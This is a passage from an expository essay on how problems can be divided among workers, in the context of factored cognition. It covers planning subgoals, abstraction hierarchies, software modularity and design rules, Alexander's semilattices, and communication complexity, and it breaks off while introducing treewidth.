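A planner can also avoid having to undo moves by leaving their order open. The slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* call two subgoals trivially serialisable, relative to a class of partial plans, if every plan for one of them can be extended into a plan for both. Adding moves after "put B on C" cannot produce the tower without undoing that move, but a planner that can also insert earlier moves only has to add "move C to the table" before it. HACKER began by assuming that its subgoals were independent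 and then repaired the conflicts. Korf remarks that such techniques work only where independence is a good first approximation, which is close to what Simon means by near-decomposability.

### Rubik's Cube

No such simple addition makes Rubik's Cube easy. The natural subgoals are to place the small cubes, or cubies, one at a time, but placing the next cubie usually means moving some that are already right. Korf notes that every published solution undoes earlier subgoals, at least temporarily. Subgoals that each bring the cube one move closer to the solution would avoid this. But nobody can recognise a closer state without a long search or an enormous table, so these subgoals have no usable local check.

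Anyone can see whether a cubie is in place. Korf tested whether such checks measure progress on the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, which has 3,674,160 states. He computed each state's distance from the solution, which averaged 8.76 moves, and compared these distances with four scores, one of which was the number of correctly placed cubies. None of the scores was a useful guide to the distance. States that scored almost as well as the solved cube were farther from it than the average state. Solving the cube from such a state requires moving correctly placed cubies again.

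Korf's remedy is the macro-operator, a fixed sequence of moves that the solver uses as if it were one move. A useful macro may displace correct cubies while it runs, but by the end it has put them all back and placed one more. Korf's program keeps its macros in a table, with a column for each cubie and a row for each position and orientation it might have. The program solves the cube without search by going through the columns in order, locating each cubie and running the macro in the corresponding cell.

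For the ordinary 3 × 3 × 3 Rubik's Cube, 238 macros of up to 14 moves each are enough to solve the cube from any of its roughly 4 × 10^19 states, with an average solution of 86.38 moves. A blind search at a million twists a second would take about 700,000 years on average. As with the clicking safe, macros shorten the search because their number is only the sum of the possibilities for each cubie, while the number of states is the product.

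The table is possible because the effect of a twist on a cubie depends only on where that cubie is. Korf proves that a weaker condition is also sufficient, namely that the parts can be ordered so that the effect of every move on a part depends only on that part and earlier ones. A problem can meet this condition under one description and not under another. In the Eight Puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame, the condition holds if the parts are the tiles, each with a position, but not if the parts are the positions, each holding a tile.

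So workers who each see very little can solve a problem even if its natural subgoals are non-serialisable. Whoever places the fifth cubie needs to know only where it is now and which macro to run. But the workers have to take turns, and somebody has to find the macros first. Korf's program found them in less than 15 minutes of computer time by trying sequences of moves and comparing the whole cube before and after. A solver with access to the whole cube therefore had to deal with the interactions between cubies once, before workers could place them one at a time.

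Rubik's Cube may not be typical of the problems that planning researchers study. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define a measure of difficulty called width. The time their search needs grows exponentially with width. They show that many standard test domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact, and they use the same search to break goals with several facts into a series of subgoals. This is encouraging, but test problems for planners use a formal language with a definite list of goals, which may favour problems that can be split.

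### The arithmetic of search

Subgoals can save a great deal of work even when workers must solve them in order. Suppose a solution takes twelve steps and the solver has three choices at each step. There are 3^12, or 531,441, possible sequences. If someone supplies two correct intermediate states, the solver can search for three stretches of four steps instead. Each has 3^4, or 81, possible sequences, so there are 243 in all.

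A search with b choices per step has b^(jk) sequences to consider if it solves j stretches of k steps together, but only j × b^k if it solves them separately. With three choices per step, doubling the solution from 12 to 24 steps raises the number of sequences in the undivided search from about half a million to about 282 billion, while six separate stretches of four steps have only 486 in total. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* identifies conditions under which search grows only in proportion to the length of the solution.

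The stretches need to be of similar length. If the intermediate states divide the twelve steps into ten, one and one, the search still covers 59,055 sequences, nearly all of them in the longest stretch. It matters much less if the intermediate states lie slightly off the shortest path. If the detour lengthens each stretch from four steps to five, the search covers 729 sequences.

Interaction between subproblems adds far more work. Suppose any of the 81 sequences for the first stretch would reach its subgoal, but most use up something the second stretch needs. The solver discovers this only while working on the second stretch, and has to go back and try another sequence for the first. If the third stretch depends on the other two in the same way, the solver may have to try every combination, which is 81 × 81 × 81, or 531,441 again. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency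 of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, show more generally that when j subproblems interact, the work of solving them all can return from j × b^k to b^(jk).

Some backtracking takes less work than this. If the intermediate states are wrong and the solver finds this out after one pass through the three stretches, it has tried at most 243 sequences. It could try more than 2,000 sets of wrong intermediate states before the total reached 531,441, not counting the work of finding those states. Backtracking removes the gain when each choice in one part makes the solver reconsider all the choices in another.

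### From outline to detailed plan

One way to find intermediate states is to solve a simplified problem first. The planning program ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti described in the 1970s, ranked the conditions of its operators by importance and ignored the less important ones at the start. Bacchus and Yang illustrate the method with a robot that must move from room 1 to room 2, with the door between them shut both before and after. If the planner ignores doors, the plan has one step, "go to room 2". When the planner takes doors into account again, it adds "open the door" before that step and "close the door" after it.

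An abstraction hierarchy is a series of versions of a problem, each more detailed than the last. The planner solves the simplest version first, then refines the plan level by level, treating each gap as a subproblem. Someone who divides a task among workers often does much the same by writing an outline and asking others to fill it in. This goes smoothly only if the details can be filled in without undoing the outline.

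*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) defines ordered monotonicity as the property that every refinement of an abstract plan leaves the facts established by that plan unchanged. Suppose the robot's door is locked and the key is in room 3. The robot has to walk to room 3 and back, which changes its location, a fact the abstract plan had already settled. If other steps depended on the robot being in room 1, the planner would have to work them out again.

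Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a refinement exists, as Knoblock points out. Suppose the door is bricked up, but there is another route through room 3. Nothing the planner tries at the door disturbs the rest of the outline, but no added detail can make the robot's one-step plan work. The planner must return to the higher level and choose the longer route. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) excludes this by requiring that if a detailed solution exists, every abstract solution can be refined into one without backtracking between levels. The paper gives sufficient conditions for the downward refinement property that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the description.

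Knoblock's program ALPINE looks for ordered monotonic hierarchies. It uses the operator definitions to determine which facts can affect which, then assigns the facts to levels so that work on a lower level cannot disturb a higher one. In the domains Knoblock tested, this took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds of computer time per problem. The right levels depend on the goal as well as the domain. If a robot has to move boxes between rooms, doors are usually a detail, because it can open them on the way. But if the goal is to have a certain door open, that door's state is no longer a detail, because the robot may need to plan a route to reach it.

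The downward refinement property often fails in practice. Bacchus and Yang report that in experiments with ABSTRIPS and a later planner, AbTweak, abstraction made search more efficient only with hierarchies where most abstract plans could be refined. With other hierarchies, search was sometimes slower than with no hierarchy.

Their analysis shows when this happens. Let p be the probability that a plan at one level can be refined to the next, and let B be the number of possible refinements the planner would have to consider. When p is 1, the downward refinement property holds and the planner never has to return to a higher level. When p is below 1, some plans look sound for several levels before they fail. On a path that will eventually fail, each refinable plan leads on average to about p × B more refinable plans.

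With B = 10 and p = 0.05, each plan on a false path leads on average to half a plan at the next level, so most false paths end quickly. With p = 0.5, each leads to five, and after three levels a single false start has grown to 125 plans that still look promising. The search is therefore worst at intermediate values of p, where failures are common but slow to appear. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* also concludes that abstraction helps when the probability of refinement is very low or very high but may not help in between. Bacchus and Yang add that hierarchies with very low p are rare in practice, because p would have to be below 1/B and B is usually large.

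They also find that, for a given set of probabilities, it is usually better to put the risky refinements near the top of the hierarchy and the safe ones near the bottom. A bad outline then fails before the planner has done much work on the details. Someone dividing up a task can likewise test the step most likely to fail before handing out the rest. Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT applies this idea to the hierarchies that ALPINE produces. It estimates from trial problems how often plans can be refined and rearranges the levels accordingly.

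These programs can work out which parts of a problem will interfere with each other because they start with a goal they can test for and a complete list of operators, with the conditions and effects of each. Nobody has such a list for an ill-structured problem, such as designing a school or settling a historical dispute, so people who divide one may not learn which details conflict with the outline until workers have filled them in.

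## Modules and hidden decisions in software and engineering

People who design a program or a car decide what its parts will be, whereas a chemist has to take the bonds in a molecule as they are. Designers can therefore keep the interactions between parts weak by choosing parts that depend little on one another. A module is a part built so that people working on other parts can rely on its interface and ignore how it works inside. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, write that engineers divide designs into modules to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future.

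### One program divided in two ways

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program produces a KWIC (keyword in context) index, in which readers can look up a line of text under any of its words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so "Pride and Prejudice" also gives "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It then alphabetizes and prints these circular shifts for all the lines.

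One way to divide the program is by processing step. An input module reads the lines into memory, a shift module works out the circular shifts, an alphabetiser sorts them and an output module prints them. A master module runs the other four in turn. The modules pass their results through tables in memory, whose format every programmer has to know. The input module packs four characters into each word of memory and records where each line starts. For each shift, the shift module stores the line number and the address of the first character, rather than a copy of the text. The alphabetiser reorders these pairs, and the output module uses them to find the text.

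The other way starts from design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and assigns each one to a single module. A new line storage module holds the text, and only its programmer needs to know how. Any other module that needs a character calls the function CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The circular shifter provides a similar function for the shifts, so other modules can use it as if it held a complete list of them, whether or not it does. The alphabetiser has a function that returns the shift at a given place in alphabetical order.

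Parnas lists five decisions that are likely to change and works out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if divided by steps | Modules affected if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a word | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shift, alphabetiser, output | Circular shifter |
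| Sorting everything before printing starts | Alphabetiser, output | Alphabetiser |

He calls the principle behind the second division "information hiding." Each module hides a design decision from the rest of the program, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

Parnas points out that the two divisions could produce the same finished program, with the same data and algorithms, but they differ in what each programmer has to know. If the work is divided by steps, the groups have to design the tables together before they can work separately, and that design is a major part of the job. If the work is divided by decisions, they mostly have to agree on function names and input types, so they can start working separately much earlier.

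Parnas concludes that it is almost always a mistake to divide a program into parts by starting from a flowchart of its steps. A decision about how to store text affects every step that uses the text, so dividing by steps spreads that decision over all the parts. He had also used information hiding to divide a translator for a programming language into parts. The same division worked for a compiler, which translates a whole program before running it, and for several kinds of interpreter, which translate while running it, although they do their work in very different orders.

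A team revising the forty-chapter novel could apply the same idea by making one worker responsible for its chronology. Anyone who needed to know Anna's age in chapter 31 would ask that worker, and nobody else would store or calculate dates. If the author moved the flood by a year, only that worker would have to recalculate dates, though any chapter that states an age would still have to be checked against the new chronology.

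Parnas's evidence is one example, which he says a good programmer could finish in a week or two, and some experience from student projects and the translator. He also chose the changes himself. Mary Shaw and David Garlan, in their textbook *Software Architecture* (1996), considered a different change to the same program, leaving out shifts that begin with minor words such as "the" and "and". If each step passes its text straight to the next, a programmer only has to insert a filter between two steps. With Parnas's modules, the programmer has to alter an existing module or add a new one that may slow the program down. The order of work is therefore often a poor guide to where to split a program, but it can be a good one when the likely changes are extra steps.

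Parnas also found a mistake in his own interface: he had specified the order in which the circular shifter must list its shifts, although the other modules did not need this. That ruled out a design in which the shifter produces them in alphabetical order from the start and leaves the alphabetiser with nothing to do. A programmer could ask for a change to the specification, but a worker in factored cognition who cannot renegotiate the interface would have to produce the shifts in the required order, and another worker would then have to sort them alphabetically.

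### Decisions fixed before the work begins

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, business scholars at Harvard, developed a more general account of modules in their book *Design Rules* (2000). One of their main tools is the design structure matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every decision in a design. A mark means that the row's decision depends on the column's. For example, if one team is designing a laptop's battery and another its case, a mark in the row for the case's thickness and the column for the battery's thickness means that the case team's decision depends on the battery team's.

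| | Battery depth | Battery cells | Case depth | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery depth | – | × | × | |
| Battery cells | × | – | | |
| Case depth | × | | – | × |
| Hinge | | | × | – |

A thicker battery needs a deeper case, so the battery team and the case team each have to wait for the other or guess. Either may have to start again when the other changes its design. The project leader can prevent this by deciding at the start that the battery compartment will be 8 millimetres deep.

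| | Compartment rule | Battery depth | Battery cells | Case depth | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment rule | – | | | | |
| Battery depth | × | – | × | | |
| Battery cells | | × | – | | |
| Case depth | × | | | – | × |
| Hinge | | | | × | – |

Both teams now depend on the rule, but not on each other. Baldwin and Clark call such a decision a design rule. It is a hub variable that someone has settled in advance, like the thermostat in the corridor of Simon's building. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes visible modules, which contain the design rules, from hidden modules, whose internal decisions do not affect any other module. The notes to Baldwin and Clark's interview on The Innovation Show podcast add that design rules are explicit, and that people who had no part in the original design can use them to build something compatible.

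Their main historical example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. IBM fixed the instructions that every processor in the family had to carry out and how devices such as disk drives connected to it. Separate teams could then design the processors and the devices, and other companies later sold their own devices that plugged into IBM's machines.

Design rules also let people improve one part without changing the rest. Suppose a product has four parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to make the product better by 1 or worse by 1. If the parts work only as a set, the designers have to accept all four new versions or none. They gain 4 with probability 1/16, 2 with probability 4/16, and otherwise nothing, so the average gain is 0.75. If they can accept or reject each part separately, they gain 1 from each part half the time, and the average gain is 2.

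Baldwin and Clark treat the freedom to keep the old version as an option, in the financial sense of a right to do something without an obligation to do it. In their book they assume that the value of a new design follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on the value of the old one. If the designers can reject a bad result, one attempt gains 0.40σ on average. Now they split the product into j equal, independent modules. Each has a standard deviation of σ/√j, so the total gain is:

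j × 0.40 × σ/√j = 0.40σ√j

With 25 modules, one round of redesign is therefore worth five times as much as before.

The designers can also try several versions of a module and keep the best. A second attempt raises the average gain from 0.40 to 0.68 standard deviations. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, also by Baldwin and Clark, states the conditions for this gain, including that nobody knows the outcomes in advance and people can rank them afterwards. So the gain from having ten workers answer the same subproblem depends on a local check that can rank their answers.

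Clark and Baldwin also count the costs of creating the modular architecture, running the experiments and replacing modules on which many others depend. Estimating σ for a real design is hard because a new design has no history of market prices from which to calculate it. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) applied design structure matrices and option values to Parnas's index program and got results consistent with his conclusions. This supports the theory only a little, because they analyzed the same small program that Parnas did and the results depend on the values they assumed.

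The rule about the battery compartment works because its author knew that the battery and the case would compete for depth. If heat from the battery can also warp the case and no rule mentions heat, both teams can follow the rules and still produce a laptop that fails. Whoever writes the rules must therefore already know how the parts interact. People usually fill in a design structure matrix by asking those who do the work which other people's decisions they have to wait for, so the product or process must already exist. Someone writing rules for a new kind of problem has no one to ask, and in factored cognition that person is also a worker who has only fifteen minutes.

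Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of the System/360 operating system, wanted every programmer on the project to see all of the design documents. Parnas thought that programmers would work better if they were shielded from the details of other people's parts. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks replied that this requires complete and accurate definitions of every interface, and that relying on perfect definitions would lead to disaster. He wanted an information system that would expose interface errors and prompt people to correct them. In the 1995 edition he conceded that Parnas had been right about information hiding. But programmers can talk to one another when a definition turns out to be wrong, which workers in factored cognition may be unable to do. In the talk *Designing governance, ecosystems and interorganizational relationships for creating value and innovation*,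 Baldwin objects to the idea that design rules are simply what a central designer announces to everyone else, because she thinks it cannot explain design in networks of independent firms and open-source projects.

### Linux and Mozilla

A design structure matrix can also show how far a change might spread. Suppose we mark indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. If the hinge depends on the case, the case on the battery, and the battery on its cells, we mark the hinge as depending on the cells. We also mark each decision as depending on itself. The propagation cost is the share of the table's entries that are then marked. In the first laptop table, every decision can affect every other, so the propagation cost is 100 per cent. In the table with the compartment rule, 13 of the 25 entries are marked, so it is 52 per cent. Both tables began with six direct dependencies, so counting only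 those would have missed the improvement.

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, applied this measure to the Linux operating system, which volunteers had developed as open source, and the Mozilla web browser, which began as a commercial product at Netscape. They treated each source file as a part and each call from one file to a function in another as a dependence. In the 2004 version of their study, which compared releases with just under 1,700 files each, the propagation cost was 17.4 per cent for Mozilla and 5.2 per cent for Linux. A change to an average file could therefore affect about 290 files in Mozilla and fewer than 90 in Linux, even though Linux had more direct dependencies for its size.

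A browser and an operating system do different jobs, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of how people organised the work. Mozilla's own history is better evidence. Netscape released the browser's code to the public in 1998, and developers redesigned it later that year to make it more modular. Its propagation cost fell to 2.8 per cent, lower than that of Linux. So developers can remove most of the paths by which changes might spread, at least in an existing program whose dependencies they can trace. The Mozilla developers could also see the whole program, unlike workers in factored cognition.

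Propagation cost can overstate or understate dependence. It gives a long chain of calls the same weight as a direct call, although most changes stop having effects partway along the chain. It also misses any dependence that does not appear as a function call, such as when two files rely on the same unstated date format. A low propagation cost therefore doesn't prove that a worker can safely ignore the other files.

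In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compare pairs of programs that do similar jobs. In every pair, the program from the more loosely organised group was more modular, and propagation cost differed by up to a factor of eight. This fits the hypothesis that products mirror the organisations that make them. People who rarely talk to one another may have to design separable parts. But it may instead be that scattered volunteers can develop only programs that split well, in which case we can learn little from the result about what would happen if they took on a tightly connected one.

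### Concerns that cross every boundary

Some requirements affect most modules however a designer divides the program. For example, a bank may want its software to record every transaction or to check the user's permission before every action. Gregor Kiczales and colleagues, in *Aspect-Oriented Programming* (1997), call such requirements cross-cutting.

One of their examples is a program that cleans up scanned images. Programmers could write it clearly as a set of filters, each of which goes through an image pixel by pixel and produces a new one. This version had 768 lines, but it wasted time and memory because each filter stored a whole image for the next one to read. Merging the loops of neighbouring filters avoided most of this waste, but the merged version had 35,213 lines, and the separate filters were no longer easy to find in it.

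Kiczales and colleagues proposed that programmers keep the filters separate and write the rules for merging them elsewhere. A program called a weaver then combines the two. Their version of the image program had 1,039 lines, not counting the weaver. Programmers can write each concern in one place, but the weaver has to work on all the filters together, just as Korf's program needed the whole cube to find its macros.

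Peri Tarr and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem in *N Degrees of Separation* (1999). Suppose a program handles ten kinds of document and can do six things with each, such as print, check or save it. If the code has one module for each kind of document, adding a seventh operation means changing all ten modules. If it has one module for each operation, adding an eleventh kind of document means changing all six. Tarr and colleagues call this the tyranny of the dominant decomposition, because most programming languages make programmers choose one way of dividing the code and scatter everything that does not fit it across modules.

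How much trouble this causes for separate workers depends on the concern. Logging needs only one line of instructions in every worker's context, such as "record the time and the user's name whenever money moves". Security is harder. The worker who writes the payment module may assume that the login module has already checked the user's permission, while the login module's author assumes that the payment module will check it again. Each module makes sense under its author's assumption, and testing either one alone may find nothing wrong. Someone who foresaw this particular mistake could prevent it with a rule that every module must check permission itself.

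### Performance that depends on the whole

Karl Ulrich's *The Role of Product Architecture in the Manufacturing Firm* (1995) defines a product's architecture as the way its functions are allocated to its physical components. In a fully modular product, each component performs one function, and changing one component does not require changing another. In an integral product, several components may share a function, or one component may perform several. Some motorcycles, for example, have no separate frame, because the casing of the engine and gearbox carries the load. This saves weight, but engineers cannot redesign the engine without also redesigning the structure that holds the motorcycle together.

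Ulrich argues that a modular architecture suits performance that depends on one component, such as the brightness of a lamp. A modular product can work well, but qualities that depend on most of its components, such as a motorcycle's weight, size and aerodynamic drag, often improve when engineers design those components together.

Suppose the rules for an aircraft set one weight limit for the wing and another for the tail. To meet its limit, the wing team has to spend €50,000 on removing the last kilogram. The tail team could remove one more kilogram for €10,000, but it has already met its limit and has no reason to do so. Both parts pass their local checks, but the aircraft costs €40,000 more than it needs to for its weight. If the two teams could talk, they would move a kilogram from the tail's limit to the wing's.

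Workers who cannot talk to each other could still make this trade if the interface gave a price for weight instead of a limit. If both teams knew that saving a kilogram was worth €30,000, the wing team would leave its last kilogram in place and the tail team would remove one more. But finding the right price usually takes several rounds of asking the teams what they would do at different prices. A price also works best for smooth trade-offs like weight. A price would not have led anyone to use the engine casing as a frame, because that idea changes which parts exist, and a worker asked to design a lighter frame cannot answer that there should be no frame.

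How much this limit matters depends on what the asker wants. Someone who needs any correct proof or any working program may accept a modular answer, even if a shorter proof or a faster program exists. If only the best answer will do, design rules may exclude it before the work starts. Dividing the problem more finely does not necessarily help. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, overly fine modules led to cycling without improvement.

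### From trees to overlapping sets

The architect Christopher Alexander tried to calculate where to divide a design, but later doubted the kind of division he had been looking for. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), he argues that designers divide problems under familiar headings, such as economics or acoustics, that may not match how the requirements interact. These headings can therefore mislead designers for much the same reason as the steps in Parnas's flowchart.

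Alexander's main example is a village in India. He listed 141 requirements, on matters such as religion, cattle, water and farming, and judged which of the 9,870 possible pairs interacted. A computer program then divided the requirements into groups with as few interactions as possible between them, producing a tree with four main groups that split into twelve smaller ones. Alexander sketched a solution for each small group and combined the sketches step by step into a plan for the village. Like someone who writes a design rule, he had to know the interactions before the program could find weakly connected groups.

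In his 1965 essay "A City is Not a Tree", Alexander argues that the parts of a living city overlap. In a tree, any two groups are separate unless one lies inside the other. In what he calls a semilattice, two groups may overlap, and the elements they share form a group of their own. A tree built on 20 elements can contain at most 19 groups of two or more elements, while a semilattice on the same elements can contain over a million.

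One of Alexander's examples is a street corner in Berkeley, California, with a drugstore, a traffic light and a newspaper rack. People waiting for the light to change look at the papers in the rack, and some buy one, so the light is part of both the traffic system and the system that sells newspapers. A plan that assigned traffic to one department and shops to another could not represent that connection. He also cites Ruth Glass's study of Middlesbrough in England, which found that the areas served by schools, youth clubs, post offices and shops did not coincide with one another or with the neighbourhoods she had identified.

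Alexander thinks planners produce tree-shaped plans because trees are easier to think about. If people have to remember an orange, a watermelon, a tennis ball and an American football, they may group them as two fruits and two balls, or as two small round things and two large egg-shaped ones. He claims nobody can picture both groupings at once. He supports his claim that tree-shaped plans harm cities mostly with examples, such as Brasília and other planned towns, and he doesn't measure how much better an overlapping plan would work. The argument about trees as a way of dividing problems doesn't depend on that claim, since the overlaps he describes are easy to find.

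Factored cognition usually has the form of a tree, because each worker answers to the one who asked the question, but the material that workers use can still overlap. The workers on traffic and on shops can both read a description of the same traffic light without harm if neither changes it. A conflict arises when the traffic worker moves the light to the next corner. That is a good answer to the traffic subproblem, and the worker has no reason to mention newspapers. Making one worker responsible for the light and telling everyone else to treat it as fixed can prevent the conflict, but this again requires knowing in advance that the light matters to both. It also means that a worker who finds a much better place for the newspaper rack can't use it if that requires moving the light.

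## How much information must cross between the parts

An instruction to treat a traffic light as fixed takes one line, while a safe summary of a novel's chapter may have to be nearly as long as the chapter. Computer scientists have two exact ways to measure how much the parts of a problem depend on each other. Communication complexity is the number of bits that two workers must exchange when each holds half of a problem. Treewidth, which applies to problems with many parts, measures how many decisions someone has to consider together.

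### Two workers and a count of bits

Andrew Yao introduced communication complexity in 1979. Two workers, traditionally called Alice and Bob, each have an input that the other cannot see, such as a string of n bits. They want to answer a question that depends on both inputs. In the version Roughgarden (2015) describes in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, Alice and Bob cooperate fully and can agree on a procedure, or protocol, before they see their inputs. Each message can depend only on the sender's own input and the earlier messages. The communication complexity of the question is the number of bits that the best correct protocol uses in its worst case.

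Alice can always send Bob her whole string and let him announce the answer, which takes n + 1 bits. The interface is narrow if they can manage with far fewer. The two have unlimited time to think, so workers with only fifteen minutes need at least as many bits as Alice and Bob do.

In the parity problem, Alice and Bob want to know whether their strings contain an even or an odd number of ones in total. Alice counts her ones and sends Bob one bit for "even" or "odd". Bob combines it with his own count and sends back the answer, so two bits are enough however long the strings are.

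Parity shows that two parts can interact strongly while exchanging little information. Suppose Bob has to add a final digit to his string so that his and Alice's strings together contain an even number of ones. Changing any one of Alice's bits changes which digit is right. If we judged interaction by changing one answer and seeing whether others then need correcting, the two parts would look completely entangled. Yet Bob needs only one bit from Alice, telling him whether her string has an odd or even number of ones.

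In the equality problem, Alice and Bob want to know whether their n-bit strings are identical. To be certain, they must exchange at least n bits. There are 2^n possible strings, but with fewer than n bits there are fewer than 2^n possible conversations. So there must be two different strings, x and y, that lead to the same conversation when both Alice and Bob hold x as when both hold y. If Alice holds x and Bob holds y, Alice sees the same messages as when both hold x, and Bob sees the same messages as when both hold y, so they have that conversation again and wrongly conclude that their strings match.

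If Alice and Bob accept a small risk of error, they need to exchange very few bits. Suppose they share a list of random numbers and use it to select about half of the positions in the string. Alice sends the parity of her bits in those positions, and Bob compares it with his. The parities always match if the strings are identical and differ half the time if they are not, so two such tests miss a difference 25 per cent of the time, and twenty miss it about once in a million. Alice and Bob could compare two copies of the forty-chapter novel, which is nearly five million bits of text, by exchanging about twenty bits. If they have only private random numbers, they need on the order of log n bits, according to *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019).

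### Two diaries

Random tests do not help in the same way if Alice and Bob are looking for something in common. Suppose each has a diary of n hours, marked free or busy, and they want to know whether there is an hour when both are free. This is called the disjointness problem because the answer is no when their sets of free hours are disjoint, or have no hour in common.

The argument that certainty requires at least n bits resembles the one for equality. There are 2^n cases in which Bob is free exactly when Alice is busy, and the answer in each is no. With fewer than n bits, two of these cases must lead to the same conversation. Alice's diaries in those two cases differ, so at some hour she is free in one and busy in the other. If the diary in which she is free is paired with Bob's diary from the other case, both are free at that hour. The conversation does not change, so they still answer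 no and miss an hour that suits them both.

For disjointness, Alice and Bob must still exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they share random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this in 1992, and Razborov published a simpler proof that year. In Razborov's difficult cases, Alice and Bob are each free for a quarter of the hours and share either one free hour or none. A single difference in the equality problem changes half of all the random parities, but a single shared free hour has no comparable effect because each diary looks ordinary on its own.

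Razborov's proof groups pairs of diaries by the conversation they produce. Each group contains every pairing of a diary of Alice's that fits the conversation with a diary of Bob's that fits it. If there are few possible conversations, some groups must contain very many pairs with no shared hour. Razborov showed that these groups also contain a substantial share of the pairs with one shared hour. Alice and Bob give the same answer for every pair in a group, so they are often wrong.

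This difficulty would rarely appear with random diaries. If each hour is free with probability one half, two diaries of 100 hours have no free hour in common about once in three trillion cases. Alice and Bob could always answer yes without exchanging anything and almost never be wrong, and changing one hour would almost never affect the answer. Tests on typical cases would therefore show almost no interaction, even though the worst cases need a wide interface.

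| Problem | Bits needed for certainty | Bits needed if a small error is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 2 |
| Equality | About n | About 20 for one error in a million, with shared random numbers |
| Disjointness | About n | Proportional to n |

Disjointness takes less communication if the sets are small. If each worker has only k free hours, a protocol found by Håstad and Wigderson uses a number of bits proportional to k, however long the diaries are. As *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains, the workers share a list of random sets of hours. Alice sends the position of the first set that contains all her free hours, which takes about k bits. Bob can then ignore his free hours outside that set, which is about half of them if the two have none in common. He replies in the same way, and the messages keep getting shorter.

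Checking two chapters of a novel for contradictions includes a disjointness problem, which means deciding whether two sets have any member in common. Here the sets are the facts one chapter asserts and the facts the other denies, and the chapters contradict each other if any fact is in both. If any combination of facts can occur, the number of bits that workers reading separate chapters must exchange grows in proportion to the number of possible facts, however they summarize the chapters. Real chapters are more predictable, so a worker may be able to leave out what any reader would assume.

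All these limits apply to a particular cut, or way of dividing the input between the workers. If Alice instead takes the mornings from both diaries and Bob takes the afternoons, each can look for shared free hours without the other's help and report the result in one bit. A problem that requires a lot of communication across one cut may therefore require very little across another.

For most questions, however, no equal division of the input allows a narrow interface. Suppose two workers each hold ten bits of a twenty-bit input. There are 2^1,048,576 different yes-or-no questions about the input, because each of its 1,048,576 possible values can have either answer. Counting the possible protocols shows that those using at most eight bits answer fewer than 2^262,000 of these questions, even if we allow all 184,756 ways of dividing the input equally. Most of the remaining questions have no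 pattern that anyone would care about, so this count does not tell us how many useful questions lack a narrow interface.

### Summaries and follow-up questions

The number of bits also depends on who can send messages. In the index problem, Alice has a string of n bits, and Bob has the number of a position and wants to know which bit is there. If only Alice can send a message, she must send n bits for Bob to be certain of the answer, and a number proportional to n even if he accepts some errors. If Bob can send a message first, he sends the position and she sends back one bit. For a string of a million bits, this takes 21 bits instead of a million.

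A worker who summarises chapter 3 of the novel is in Alice's position, and the worker with chapter 31 is in Bob's. A safe summary is long, and a shorter one risks a handoff loss, which is a drop in success from passing on a summary instead of everything done so far. A follow-up question about which hand the doctor uses is very short. In factored cognition the first worker may have gone, in which case another worker has to reread chapter 3 to answer it, which takes time but keeps the interface narrow. A question helps only if Bob knows which detail to ask about. If chapter 31 relies on hundreds of details and any of them might be wrong, he has to compare two long lists again.

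Several rounds of conversation can help even when neither worker starts with a specific question. In one of Roughgarden's examples, two workers, Alice and Bob, both know which pairs in a group of n people are acquainted. Alice has a list of people who all know one another, and Bob has a list of people who are all strangers to one another. The lists can share at most one person, and the workers want to know whether they share anyone.

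If Alice has someone on her list who knows fewer than half of the group, she names that person. If the person is not on Bob's list, Alice and Bob can discard everyone the person does not know, because none of those people are on Alice's list. Otherwise, Bob names someone on his list who knows at least half of the group, and if that person is not on Alice's list, they discard everyone the person knows. Each round at least halves the group. If neither can name anyone suitable, the lists have nobody in common. The conversation takes on the order of (log n)² bits, while a single message from Alice would need a number of bits proportional to n.

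Accepting an approximate answer can also reduce how much information must cross between the parts. Suppose forty workers each read one chapter of a novel in order and pass a note to the next, and the last must say how many different words the novel contains. For an exact count, the note must be long enough to record which words have already occurred, and in the worst case its length is proportional to the size of the vocabulary. Sending a note through the book p times reduces this bound only by a factor of p. Roughgarden also describes a 1999 method by Alon, Matias and Szegedy that is very likely to come within a chosen percentage of the right number, using a note whose length grows only with the logarithms of the length of the text and the size of the dictionary.

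### Separators and treewidth

Most divided tasks have more than two parts. Suppose a museum must choose warm or cool lighting for each of its twenty rooms, and the cost of each choice depends on the choices in neighbouring rooms. We can draw a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that a rule or a cost connects. The graph resembles a design structure matrix, except that its lines have no direction.

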